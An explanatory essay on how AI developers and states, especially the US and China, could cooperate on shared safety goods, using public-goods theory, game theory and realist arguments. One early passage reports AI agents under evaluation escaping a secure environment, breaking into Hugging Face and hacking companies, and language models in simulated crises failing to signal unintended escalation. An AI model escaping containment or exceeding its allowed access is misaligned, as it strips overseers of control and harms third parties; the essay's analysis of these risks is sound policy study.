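# International cooperation between AI developers and states on shared safety goods

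## What shared safety goods are and who could supply them

A shared safety good is an outcome or resource that benefits AI developers and states together, including those that did nothing to bring it about. If one company publishes a test for whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon, its competitors can run the same test. If two governments keep an agreement not to build a system that nobody could switch off, countries outside the agreement are safer too.

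The leading AI companies and the two countries where most of them are based, the United States and China, are best placed to supply such goods, but they are rivals. The companies compete for customers, and the countries compete for economic and military advantage. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), many experts want more international cooperation on AI safety, while others regard cooperation on AI as an unacceptable risk to national security.

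### Frontier models and the harms that cross borders

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. During training, the developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced systems of the day. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies, the frontier developers, do it. By one count, about 65% of notable models from 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China.

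Harm from such models can cross borders in at least three ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. Misuse is the best documented. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in hacking operations, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Pathogens and malware made with a model's help can spread to other countries.

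The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses a definition adopted by a panel of 40 experts: loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Until recently, this was mostly a subject for laboratory studies and thought experiments. Then, in July 2026, AI agents (systems that act on computers with little supervision) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also got out of a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies. The UN panel put basic cybersecurity lapses first among the causes and did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that a local failure could spread across national borders and that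 AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. A national border would not have stopped the agents from moving between company networks.

Accidents mistaken for attacks are the most speculative of the three. If an escaped AI agent broke into a foreign ministry, the ministry would have to decide whether somebody had sent it. A state that fires a nuclear missile cannot expect to hide, because satellites detect the launch and forensic work identifies the material, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will make it impossible to attribute an attack with confidence. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some evidence of how opponents interpret accidents. It had language models play the leaders of two states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 18 of them, the rules of the game escalated at least one move further than the player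 had intended. No model ever told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. These games are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave, though studies of real crises describe the same misreading. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a scenario in which an AI system misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres, launches jamming drones and sets off a regional conflict at $5.5 trillion, within a range of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That figure averages existing estimates of the cost of a war over Taiwan and does not measure how likely the scenario is.

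### Two tests for a good

Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can keep others from using them and whether one party's use leaves less for everyone else. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces this scheme to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public expenditure. Food and cars are private goods because the seller can refuse a buyer and one person's use leaves less for others. A toll road or a streaming service is a club good because many people can use it at once but the owner can restrict access. Ocean fish are a common good because any boat can catch them and each catch leaves fewer. Street lighting is a public good because no one on the street can be excluded from it and one more pedestrian doesn't reduce the light for others.

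Free riding is benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it. A resident who evades local taxes still benefits from street lighting, but a driver who refuses to pay a toll can be kept off the road. The discussion below therefore relies mainly on the exclusion test, which is whether people who don't pay can be kept from using a good. Public goods fail this test, so they tend to be undersupplied. Khomyn, in *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, applies this to AI companies, arguing that each bears only a fraction of the damage from a catastrophic failure but collects the rewards of moving fast.

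Five safety goods come out of the two tests like this:

| Good | Can others be shut out? | Does use diminish it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test method | No | Hardly | Public |
| Incident warning | Yes, the sender picks the recipients | No | Club |
| Security of model files | From the protection, yes; from the safety it brings, no | The guards and hardware, yes | Private means with a public benefit |
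| Mutual restraint on a dangerous capability | No | No | Public |
| Verification tools | Yes, until someone publishes the design | The design, no; inspectors' time, yes | Club, with good reasons to make it public |

Whether people can be kept from using a safety good made of information often depends on a decision by its owner. A test method is a trade secret until its owner publishes it, and then anyone can copy it for free. The UK AI Safety Institute (a government body that tests advanced models, since renamed the AI Security Institute) publishes testing software called Inspect, and a foundation in Singapore publishes a similar platform called Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues report that an international network of such institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise. A test method stays useful however many people use it, but a particular set of test questions may not. If the questions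 get into the data developers use to train their next model, scores go up without any gain in ability.

An incident warning is different because the sender chooses who receives it. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, they formed a club with two members. Warnings are valuable because each party may know only part of what happened. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model, or that a user got help with a weapon, but not the harm that follows elsewhere. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that theft of weights, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of the developer's control should trigger an international alarm before anyone has confirmed harm, much as World Health Organization rules require notice of a single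 case of smallpox. They tested their criteria on ten incidents, some real and some constructed variants. Five qualified for international coordination and two for a lower-grade alert. The criteria excluded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. A warning system can miss the incidents it was set up to catch if its members have not first agreed on what counts as one.

Securing model weights is partly a private good and partly a shared one. Security on one company's servers protects only that company's weights, so it is an ordinary private purchase. But it also benefits the public, because a stolen model in the hands of a criminal group or a hostile army endangers people who never did business with the company. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights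 from American companies, though he offers no proof. If he is right, companies are providing too little security even where they have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights. Rivals could still share part of the work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common technical standards for protecting weights, modeled on international cryptography standards, with each party keeping its own implementation secret.

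Mutual restraint is the purest public good of the five and probably the hardest to supply. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, meeting in Venice, called on states to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* prints their statement, which refers to "red lines" from an earlier meeting in Beijing. These rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. If nobody builds such a system, a state that rejects the red lines is as safe from it as the states that accept them, and may also gain a lead over those states. Every capable party also has to keep up its restraint for as long as the danger lasts, whereas a test method has to be published only once.

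Verification means checking that another party is doing what it agreed to do, for example by confirming how much computing power went into training a model. A state could develop the tools for this and keep them to itself, but they would convince nobody, because rivals might suspect a hidden backdoor that let the owner fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, which is a practical argument for giving the tools away. Data centre owners would still control whether inspectors could enter to use them.

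### A public outcome from private means

AI safety in general also has a public benefit but private inputs. A low risk of catastrophe is a public good by both tests, like a stable climate. But the means of achieving it do not share these properties, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by researchers at Oxford, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. Computing power, research funding and expert staff are rival and excludable. They are also very unevenly spread. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Access to the models is scarcer still, since the leading companies keep their most capable systems in-house and outside testers can examine these only by invitation.

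Because chips, experts and access to models can be withheld, a government may sincerely want a low risk of catastrophe and still refuse to share the resources that would help achieve it. But these resources can also be bargained over. A company can open a model to one trusted evaluator but not to its competitors, and a state can lend its testers to an ally, without first persuading the whole world to take part.

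Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety into three layers. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable AI systems, testing frameworks, and safety protocols. Much of it can be shared widely without losing value, but competing states hesitate to share safety techniques that also make models more capable. The knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of AI and how to govern it. It becomes more valuable as more people take part, but the expertise to use it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. The institutional layer consists of governance frameworks and procedures such as incident response plans, which any country can copy if it has trained people to carry them out.

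One concern about calling AI safety a "global" public good is that it may weaken the moral argument for leading developers and the states that host them to act. Most discussion treats safety as their responsibility. If the duty is instead spread over nearly 200 countries, most of which build no frontier models, there may be nobody in particular to hold responsible when things go wrong. Companies might also invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give away results they paid for. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal commentary on a UN Security Council meeting about AI, uses the old adage that when everyone is in charge, no one is.

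Calling AI safety a "global public good" can blur who is responsible for it, but the problem seems to lie more in loose drafting than in the concept. The Venice statement uses the phrase and still puts the burden on frontier developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear, aviation and food safety, so that responsibilities stay clear as the arrangements widen.

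### Who could supply them

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two forms of cooperation, coordination and collaboration. In coordination, the parties acknowledge a shared view or goal and each pursues it independently. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed common aims for AI without undertaking any joint work. In collaboration, the parties act jointly, as when the American and British AI safety institutes tested models together. The difference matters between rivals because joint work brings people, data and systems into contact, which gives each side chances to spy or sabotage that parallel action does not.

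Cooperation can involve four relationships: state with state, developer with developer, developer with its own government, and developer with a foreign government. Developers hold most of the knowledge and states hold the legal power, so most of the five goods require both.

States can sign treaties and compel companies on their territory, but they often lack information. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, leading companies in the US and China do not currently give their governments the information they would need to send through the new channel between Washington and Beijing.

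Developers have that information, but they compete, and a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful one, as Bengio and colleagues note. Still, developers lose little by sharing some knowledge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the product of an international meeting of AI scientists, points to "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would gain from sharing widely.

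The gap between a developer and its own government is different in the United States and China. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to the Delo commentary, although some states have passed such laws. The main federal testing agency has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has ample power over its technology companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Many of the people who could evaluate these models work at private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access.

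A foreign government has the least influence over a developer, but it controls access to its own market. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office in Brussels. A proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, which appears in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), would go further. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. Most of these countries could not build a rival to the leading models, but together they have many of the customers.

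## When cooperation on a public good holds

A company or state that could supply a shared safety good may choose not to, even when everyone would gain if they all did. The standard explanation comes from economics. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational members of a large group will not voluntarily contribute to a common benefit, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, unless someone forces them to or offers each contributor a separate reward.

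Suppose ten AI developers can each do one unit of safety work, such as building a test that all ten can use. Each unit takes 1 from the developer that does it and returns 0.3 to each of the ten, including that developer. The group gets back 3 in total, but the developer that did the work is 0.7 worse off than if it had done nothing, whatever the others do. If nobody else contributes, it gets 0 by abstaining and loses 0.7 by contributing. If the other nine all contribute, it gets 2.7 by abstaining and 2 by contributing. So all ten abstain and get nothing, when each could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others choose, yet all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does.

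Larger groups are worse at providing public goods. If the same total benefit of 3 were spread over 100 developers, each would get back only 0.03 for every 1 it spent. Olson adds that a large group is less likely to contain a few members who would gain enough to pay for the good between them. A large group also costs more to organise, because somebody has to find the members, bargain over their shares and run whatever body they set up.

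### When one actor pays for everyone

If one of the ten developers instead gets 1.2 from each unit, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose after an accident, it gains 0.2 by doing the work and will do it even if nobody helps. Olson calls a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from the good to pay the whole cost. In Olson's general rule, a member will pay if its share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by the group's gain. Here the group gains 3.9, the large developer's share is 31% and the cost is 26% of the gain, so it pays. In the first example, every share was 10% and the cost was 33% of the gain, so no developer would pay.

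The good now exists, but the nine others get 0.3 each for nothing, while the developer that does the work clears only 0.2. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group also gets too little of the good. If a second unit is worth 0.8 to the large developer and 0.2 to each of the others, the group would gain 2.6 for a cost of 1, but the large developer stops after the first unit because it would gain less than the second unit costs. It also can't easily bargain for help. If it threatens to do less unless the others contribute, they have little reason to believe it, since it would suffer most from carrying out the threat.

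Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might act as privileged suppliers in AI safety, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They also warn that a great power acting alone could speed up the race. Whether a privileged supplier exists probably depends on the cost of the good. The British government gives away its testing software, Inspect, without waiting for others to share the cost, but software costs little compared with the revenue a company forgoes when it holds back a profitable model.

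For costlier goods, the frontier developers look more like what Olson calls an "intermediate" group. No member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the group is small enough that each member notices whether the others contribute. Olson's theory doesn't predict whether such a group will provide the good, only that it will need some coordination to do so. Olson compares these groups to industries with a few large firms, which only sometimes manage to keep prices high together.

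### Whether every effort counts or only one

In these examples, each contribution adds to a total. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that some public goods work differently, and *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) applies this distinction to problems that cross borders. The total of all efforts determines the supply of a summation good, such as the one over which the ten developers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Reports of AI incidents are close to a summation good, since each report adds something to what the other parties know.

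The smallest effort determines the supply of a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, which protects everyone only as well as its lowest stretch. The corresponding game is the stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose good security costs a developer 1 and is worth 3 to it only if the other nine developers have good security too. Then no developer gains by changing its choice alone, whether all ten pay or none do. Doubt about the others can still keep a developer from paying. If it thinks each of them is 90% likely to pay, independently of the rest, it puts the chance that all nine do at 39% and expects to gain about 0.16 by paying. At 80%, that chance falls to 13%, and the developer does better not to pay.

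Security against the theft of AI models is close to a weakest-link good, because a thief who wants a near-frontier model will target the least guarded company that has one. Strong protection at the leading company still has some value when the others are careless, because its model may be the most dangerous. Arce and Sandler call such goods "weaker-link", giving protection against computer viruses as one example, and in their worked games a small change in the payoffs changes the outcome. Two countries can each supply up to two units at a cost of 2 per unit. When the value of extra units falls slowly, it is stable for both to supply two. When it falls quickly, the only stable outcomes in which neither randomises have one country supplying a single unit and the other none. Their payoffs are then 1 and 3 respectively, whereas each would get 4 if both supplied two.

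The largest single effort determines the supply of a best-shot good. A new technique for making models safe is an example, because once one laboratory publishes it, others can use it without repeating the work. Developers then face a game of chicken, in which each prefers that the other do the work but both do worst if neither does. Suppose the technique is worth 3 to each of two developers and costs 2 to develop. A developer that does the work alone nets 1 while the other gets 3, and both get nothing if neither does it. When they decide independently, each does the work with probability one third in the symmetric equilibrium, so 44% of the time they end up with no technique. Each would average 2 by taking turns, compared with 1 by deciding independently. Arce and Sandler argue that an international body can help by signalling who should act, which requires countries to give up little sovereignty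 because each gains by following the signal. A second effort can still be useful, as with the two polio vaccines, so in practice a safety technique is probably a "better-shot" good, to which smaller efforts also contribute.

Free riding should be least common for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in the laboratory.

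Mutual restraint is harder to classify. It looks like a weakest-link good because one violator can undo it for everyone, but a violator may also gain a lead over its rivals. If a government believes that nobody, not even the builder, could control the forbidden system, it has nothing to gain from building it and needs only assurance that others will hold back too. A government that expects to control the system and profit from it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where knowing that others are holding back doesn't remove the temptation to build it. Two governments that agree about each other's behaviour may therefore still face different incentives because they disagree about the technology.

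### Rivals that meet again

Olson's ten developers chose once, but rivals usually face each other repeatedly, so a party that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose two states decide each month whether to build a dangerous capability or hold back. If both hold back, each gets the reward R = 3. If both build, each gets the punishment P = 1. If only one builds, it gets the temptation payoff T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. Each state weights next month's payoffs by w relative to this month's, so with w = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now. Each state holds back until the other builds, then builds every month after that.

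A state that keeps cooperating gets R every month, and R + wR + w²R and so on adds up to R/(1 − w). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later month, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating this month, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls afterward. With these numbers, w must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, so each state has to care at least half as much about next month as about this one.

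That assumes the victim notices within a month. If discovery takes k months, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ 0.5. For a delay of two months w must be at least 0.71, for four months 0.84 and for eight months 0.92. Patient governments could meet even the eight-month threshold. The condition is much harder to meet when slow detection combines with a larger gain from cheating. If cheating yields 21 a month instead of 5, the 0.5 in the condition rises to 18/20, or 0.9, and with an eight-month delay w must be about 0.987. The weight w also depends on whether the dealings will last, because a payoff counts for less if they may end before it arrives. Even a perfectly patient state would fall short of 0.987 if it thought there was a 2% chance each month that the race would end for good.

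Punishment may also stop mattering after some point, because the party that cheated has already won. The response window is the time between a secret breach and that point. If detection takes longer than the response window, the threat to stop cooperating does not deter cheating, however much the parties care about the future.

*The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006; first published in 1984) draws on computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The most robust strategy cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move, so it retaliated at once but forgave an opponent that went back to cooperating. Forgiveness weakens the deterrent a little. A rival that alternates between cheating and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and steady cooperation does at least as well only if w, the weight of the next move relative to the current one, is at least 2/3. This kind of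 cooperation doesn't require goodwill. In the First World War, small units in opposing trenches kept up a "live and let live" arrangement against their own commanders' orders.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stop it from leaving. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains by joining and by complying. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models of such agreements and concluded from both that they do little to improve on uncoordinated action when many countries share the resource.

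Suppose the ten actors in the first example are states that can sign a treaty. The signatories choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. With three signatories, a state that puts in 1 unit of work returns only 0.9 to the group, so they do nothing. With four, it returns 1.2, so all four work. Each puts in 1 and gets back 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. If one left, the other three would stop and the leaver would lose its 0.2, so it stays. A fifth state would net 0.5 by joining but gets 1.2 as an outsider, so it doesn't join. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick, because the members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, although doing less also hurts them.

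The treaty of four is stable, but it captures a gain of only 8 out of a possible 20. The six outsiders each do six times as well as a signatory, so every state would rather be one of the six, and the treaty may never start while they wait for each other to sign. This is the game of chicken again. Nor do bigger stakes help, as the same calculation for other returns shows:

| Return to each state per unit | Gain if all ten contribute | Stable number of signatories | Gain the treaty captures | Share captured |
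|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 5 | 7 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 20% |

A treaty needs every member when the good is barely worth providing, so every member stays. If the good is very valuable, the remaining signatories would carry on after a departure, and each state knows it can leave without bringing the treaty down. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved for this type of game in general that about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small.

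Repetition does not remove the limit, because states can renegotiate. Suppose all ten states are contributing and one stops. The other nine suspend their own work as punishment, and the offender makes amends by contributing again. Each of the nine gets 0.3 from the offender's work while the punishment lasts, but would get 2 if they forgave it and all ten contributed. They will therefore forgive, and because the offender can foresee this, the threat does not deter it. With only four states contributing, the three punishers would get 0.3 each by holding out and 0.2 by forgiving, so they would hold out. The limit is therefore four again, because the threat deters at that size.

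*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) describes the difference between two and three players as "huge", because the option to renegotiate starts to limit cooperation only when there are at least three. This is a reason to expect more from a deal between Washington and Beijing than from one among dozens of capable states, as long as nobody else can build the system they have agreed not to build.

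States keep most of the treaties they sign. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes credit a norm that states honour their commitments, and they doubt that treaties need penalties. The political scientist George Downs and two co-authors answer that states comply because they avoid deep commitments. Barrett's 1998 paper assumes that every state keeps its word and finds that, in the basic case, this adds no cooperation, since no norm obliges a state to sign.

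The Helsinki Protocol, which required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels, supports Downs's side. According to Arce and Sandler, most signatories had met the target or were well on the way to it when they adopted the treaty in July 1985, and they had made two-thirds of the cuts, on average, before anyone drafted it. A long list of signatures therefore does not show that a treaty changed what countries did. A broad treaty that requires little of each member can still be the best one available, and Barrett prefers it when the total cost of the good falls as more countries take part.

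Barrett treats cheating as no worse than leaving, so a treaty that can deter states from leaving also deters cheating. This depends on the other states seeing the breach. In the treaty of four, a state that secretly stops working while the other three continue gets 0.9 instead of 0.2. The treaty therefore deters open withdrawal but not hidden cheating. Software development is much easier to hide than a factory's emissions, so verification matters more for AI restraint than it does in Barrett's theory.

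Cooperation can be easier when one state benefits more than the others. The ten states in the example are identical, and payments between them would not help, because no state gains more than 0.3 from another's unit of work and a contributor needs at least 0.7 to break even. If one state gains 1.2 from each unit, it can pay each of the other nine 0.8 to contribute. Each of them is then 0.1 better off for doing the work, the payer keeps 0.4 for each unit it pays for, and all ten contribute. A state that worries about relative gains (how much a rival gains compared with itself) may refuse to pay that rival, but it could pay an ally.

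Withholding something from outsiders can also sustain cooperation. The Montreal Protocol on ozone threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett thinks the threat was believable mainly because production would otherwise have moved to non-members, which gave members their own reasons to carry it out. Such threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would hurt the members more than it helped them. The proposal that middle powers make access to their markets conditional on safety testing raises the same question, since enforcing it would mean going without the best models.

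### Rules that help small groups

Robert Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane applied the repeated game to world politics in a 1985 article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*. They identified three conditions that favour cooperation between states with no government above them: the states' interests overlap enough, the future matters to them, and there are few players. In the repeated game, interests overlap enough when the payoff from cheating a cooperating partner is not too far above the payoff from mutual cooperation. Axelrod and Keohane also argued that governments can improve these conditions. Regular meetings and reliable information make the future count for more because each party learns sooner what the others have done. Splitting a large commitment into small steps has a similar effect because it limits what a cheat can gain before the others respond.

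In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations, often without private ownership or state control. Where these arrangements lasted, users monitored one another or employed monitors who answered to them, and they used graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. A small first penalty fits Barrett's point about credibility, because imposing it does the others little harm. It also allows for honest mistakes, which matters where a rival might take an accident for an attack.

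Ostrom's evidence applies only partly to states. Barrett notes that her communities lived under governments that could have stepped in. In one of her best-known cases, a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, the cooperative that ran the fishery already had legal authority over it. AI developers also cannot see into each other's data centres the way people who fish the same bay can see each other's boats. *Learning from regulatory failure* found that in a laboratory game about a shared resource, groups with a system of penalties cooperated better than groups without one, but only about a third of the groups set one up.

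### Conditions to test against the evidence

These arguments lead to eight questions about any attempt to supply a shared safety good:

1. Does one party gain enough to pay alone? If so, it will probably supply some of the good without an agreement, though less than everyone would want.
2. How do the efforts combine? Weakest-link goods call for reassurance and for help to the least careful party, best-shot goods for an agreement on who does the work, and summation goods for some way to make each party's contribution depend on the others'.
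3. Are there so few parties that one withdrawal changes what the others do? For AI this means counting everyone who could build the dangerous system, including those outside the agreement.
4. Do the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, and how does the prize for cheating now compare with what they would lose later?
5. Can the parties detect a breach and respond to it within the response window?
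6. Would the others carry out the penalty, given what it costs them? Past cases in which they did are better evidence than the text of a treaty.
7. Do contributors get something that outsiders don't, such as market access, shared warnings or payment?
8. Does the agreement make its members do more than they would have done anyway? Wide membership and perfect compliance do not answer this, and the Helsinki Protocol did well on both.

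## Realist and transactional arguments about cooperation and alliances

Olson, Barrett and Axelrod all assume that each party cares only about its own payoff. Realists, who form one of the main schools of international relations, think governments must also consider how much others gain, because a rival that gains more from a deal may later use that advantage against its partner.

Kenneth Waltz gave the realist argument its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). International politics is anarchic, meaning only that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself. An insecure state offered a deal that benefits both sides will therefore ask who benefits more. Waltz thought such states also avoid depending on others for anything vital, even when buying it abroad would be cheaper.

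*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) starts from five assumptions: states live under anarchy, they can all hurt each other to some degree, none can be certain of another's intentions, they want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. No single assumption implies aggression, but together they give every state reason to fear the others, rely on itself and seek more power than its rivals have. On this view, alliances are "temporary marriages of convenience". Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939 and were at war with each other two years later. When Germany reunified after the Cold War, Britain and France began to worry about it at once, although all three had been close allies for almost 45 years.

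Mearsheimer accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate, and cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War. He argues that such deals must roughly reflect the balance of power and address both sides' fears of cheating, which are worse in military matters than in trade because a state that cheats militarily may gain enough to inflict a decisive defeat. He thinks institutions matter little. He saw NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and expected it to disappear or be rebuilt around the new balance of power once that threat was gone. NATO had 16 members at the time and 32 by 2024. A realist can call this expansion rebuilding, which makes the prediction hard to test.

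Realists disagree about how much power states want. Waltz thought they mainly try to keep their position, while Mearsheimer thinks they try to improve it whenever they can. Two governments that only want to avoid falling behind could both sign a mutual freeze on AI capabilities, because the leader would keep its lead and the follower would stop losing ground. They would have less reason to sign if both wanted to dominate, since the leader would be giving up its chance to win outright and the follower would be accepting second place.

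The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a Washington-area think tank, also argues that the United States is reluctant to call out violations of agreements it has signed, for fear of damaging the negotiating process, and keeps honouring them long after its opponents have stopped. It draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is available only between states that don't need it. The history of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles partly supports NIPP's complaint. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, so a penalty did come, but only after five years, which would be far too slow for AI.

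### Grieco's formula

The political scientist Joseph Grieco turned the worry about a partner's gains into a formula. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much it minds the gap between them. If k is 0, the state looks only at its own gain. With gains of 4 and 6 the deal is worth 4 − 2k, which is 2 when k is 1 and nothing when k is 2. Once k exceeds 2, the state refuses a deal that would have left it better off. In general it refuses when k is larger than V/(W − V), so it would put up with a k of 4 if the gains were 4 and 5 but only 0.5 if they were 4 and 12. The partner, meanwhile, values the original deal at 6 + 2k and is all the keener for the gap.

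Grieco thought that even allies are sensitive to gaps in gains, so that k, his measure of this sensitivity, is above zero. It should be higher between long-standing adversaries, on security issues, when a state is in decline, and when a state can easily convert its gains into other kinds of power. The United States and China meet most of these conditions over AI. Gains in AI are easy to convert, for example, because a bank, a laboratory and a cyber command can all use the same model.

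Bargaining can close a gap in gains. If the partner hands over 1 of its 6, both gain 5 and the state accepts at any value of k. The two governments can also link the deal to a second one in which the state gains 6 and the partner gains 4, so that each gains 10 in total. Money and tariffs are easy to divide this way, but it is harder to see how anyone would hand over part of a technical lead.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two faults in Grieco's formula. First, it conflicts with Grieco's claim that a state will turn down a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. If the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, so the state accepts it. Second, the formula leaves out what happens without a deal. A state facing imminent destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance however unequal the gains,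 because the alternative is worse.

Lieshout's point about the alternative matters most for AI because a catastrophe could strike both leading states. Suppose the deal with gains of 4 and 6 also spares each side an expected loss of 10. The gains become 14 and 16, the gap is still 2, and the state that gains less refuses only if k exceeds 7. An equally suspicious government that expects a loss of only 1 refuses if k exceeds 2.5.

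### When a rival's gains matter

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argues that they matter much less among many. In a simplified case, a state compares itself with the average of nine rivals and makes a deal that brings it 4 and one rival 6, while the other eight get nothing. The average rival gains only 0.67, so the state moves ahead, and the more it cares about gaps, the more it wants the deal. This is encouraging for frontier developers and middle powers, which each have several competitors, but less so for the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI computing capacity.

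Snidal also found relative gains much less important when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, but this depends on how strongly states care about them. Suppose two states get 3 each if neither builds a dangerous system and 1 each if both do, while a lone builder gets 2 and the other state 0. Neither wants to build alone, because 2 is less than 3. Under Grieco's formula, however, the lone builder's payoff becomes 2 + 2k, which exceeds 3 when k is above 0.5 and makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone builder would instead lose control of the system and bring the same disaster on both states, their payoffs would be equal, so even a government with a very high k would have no reason to build it.

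Robert Powell, in an article also published in 1991, removed the concern for relative gains from the formula. His states care only about their own payoffs, and a gap matters to them only if the partner could later use it to gain from war. Suppose a rival would have a 50% chance of winning territory worth 100 in a war that would cost it 60. It expects to lose 10, so it does not attack. If an unequal deal raises its chance to 55%, it still expects to lose 5, so the gap is harmless. But if new weapons cut the cost of the war to 52, the same deal turns an expected loss of 2 into an expected gain of 3. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, concludes from a later article by Powell that the debate had treated worry about relative gains as a cause when it is an effect of the security environment, so scholars should explain it rather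 than assume it.

If AI makes attacks easy, for example by letting one side disable the other's defences before a war starts, even small gaps in power between states become dangerous. If nuclear weapons keep war between great powers ruinous, governments can tolerate fairly large gaps. Nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks and invasion.

### Security without domination

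Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that are content with what they have still arm against each other. Many steps that make one state safer make others less safe, so the others respond and everyone is worse off. The dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

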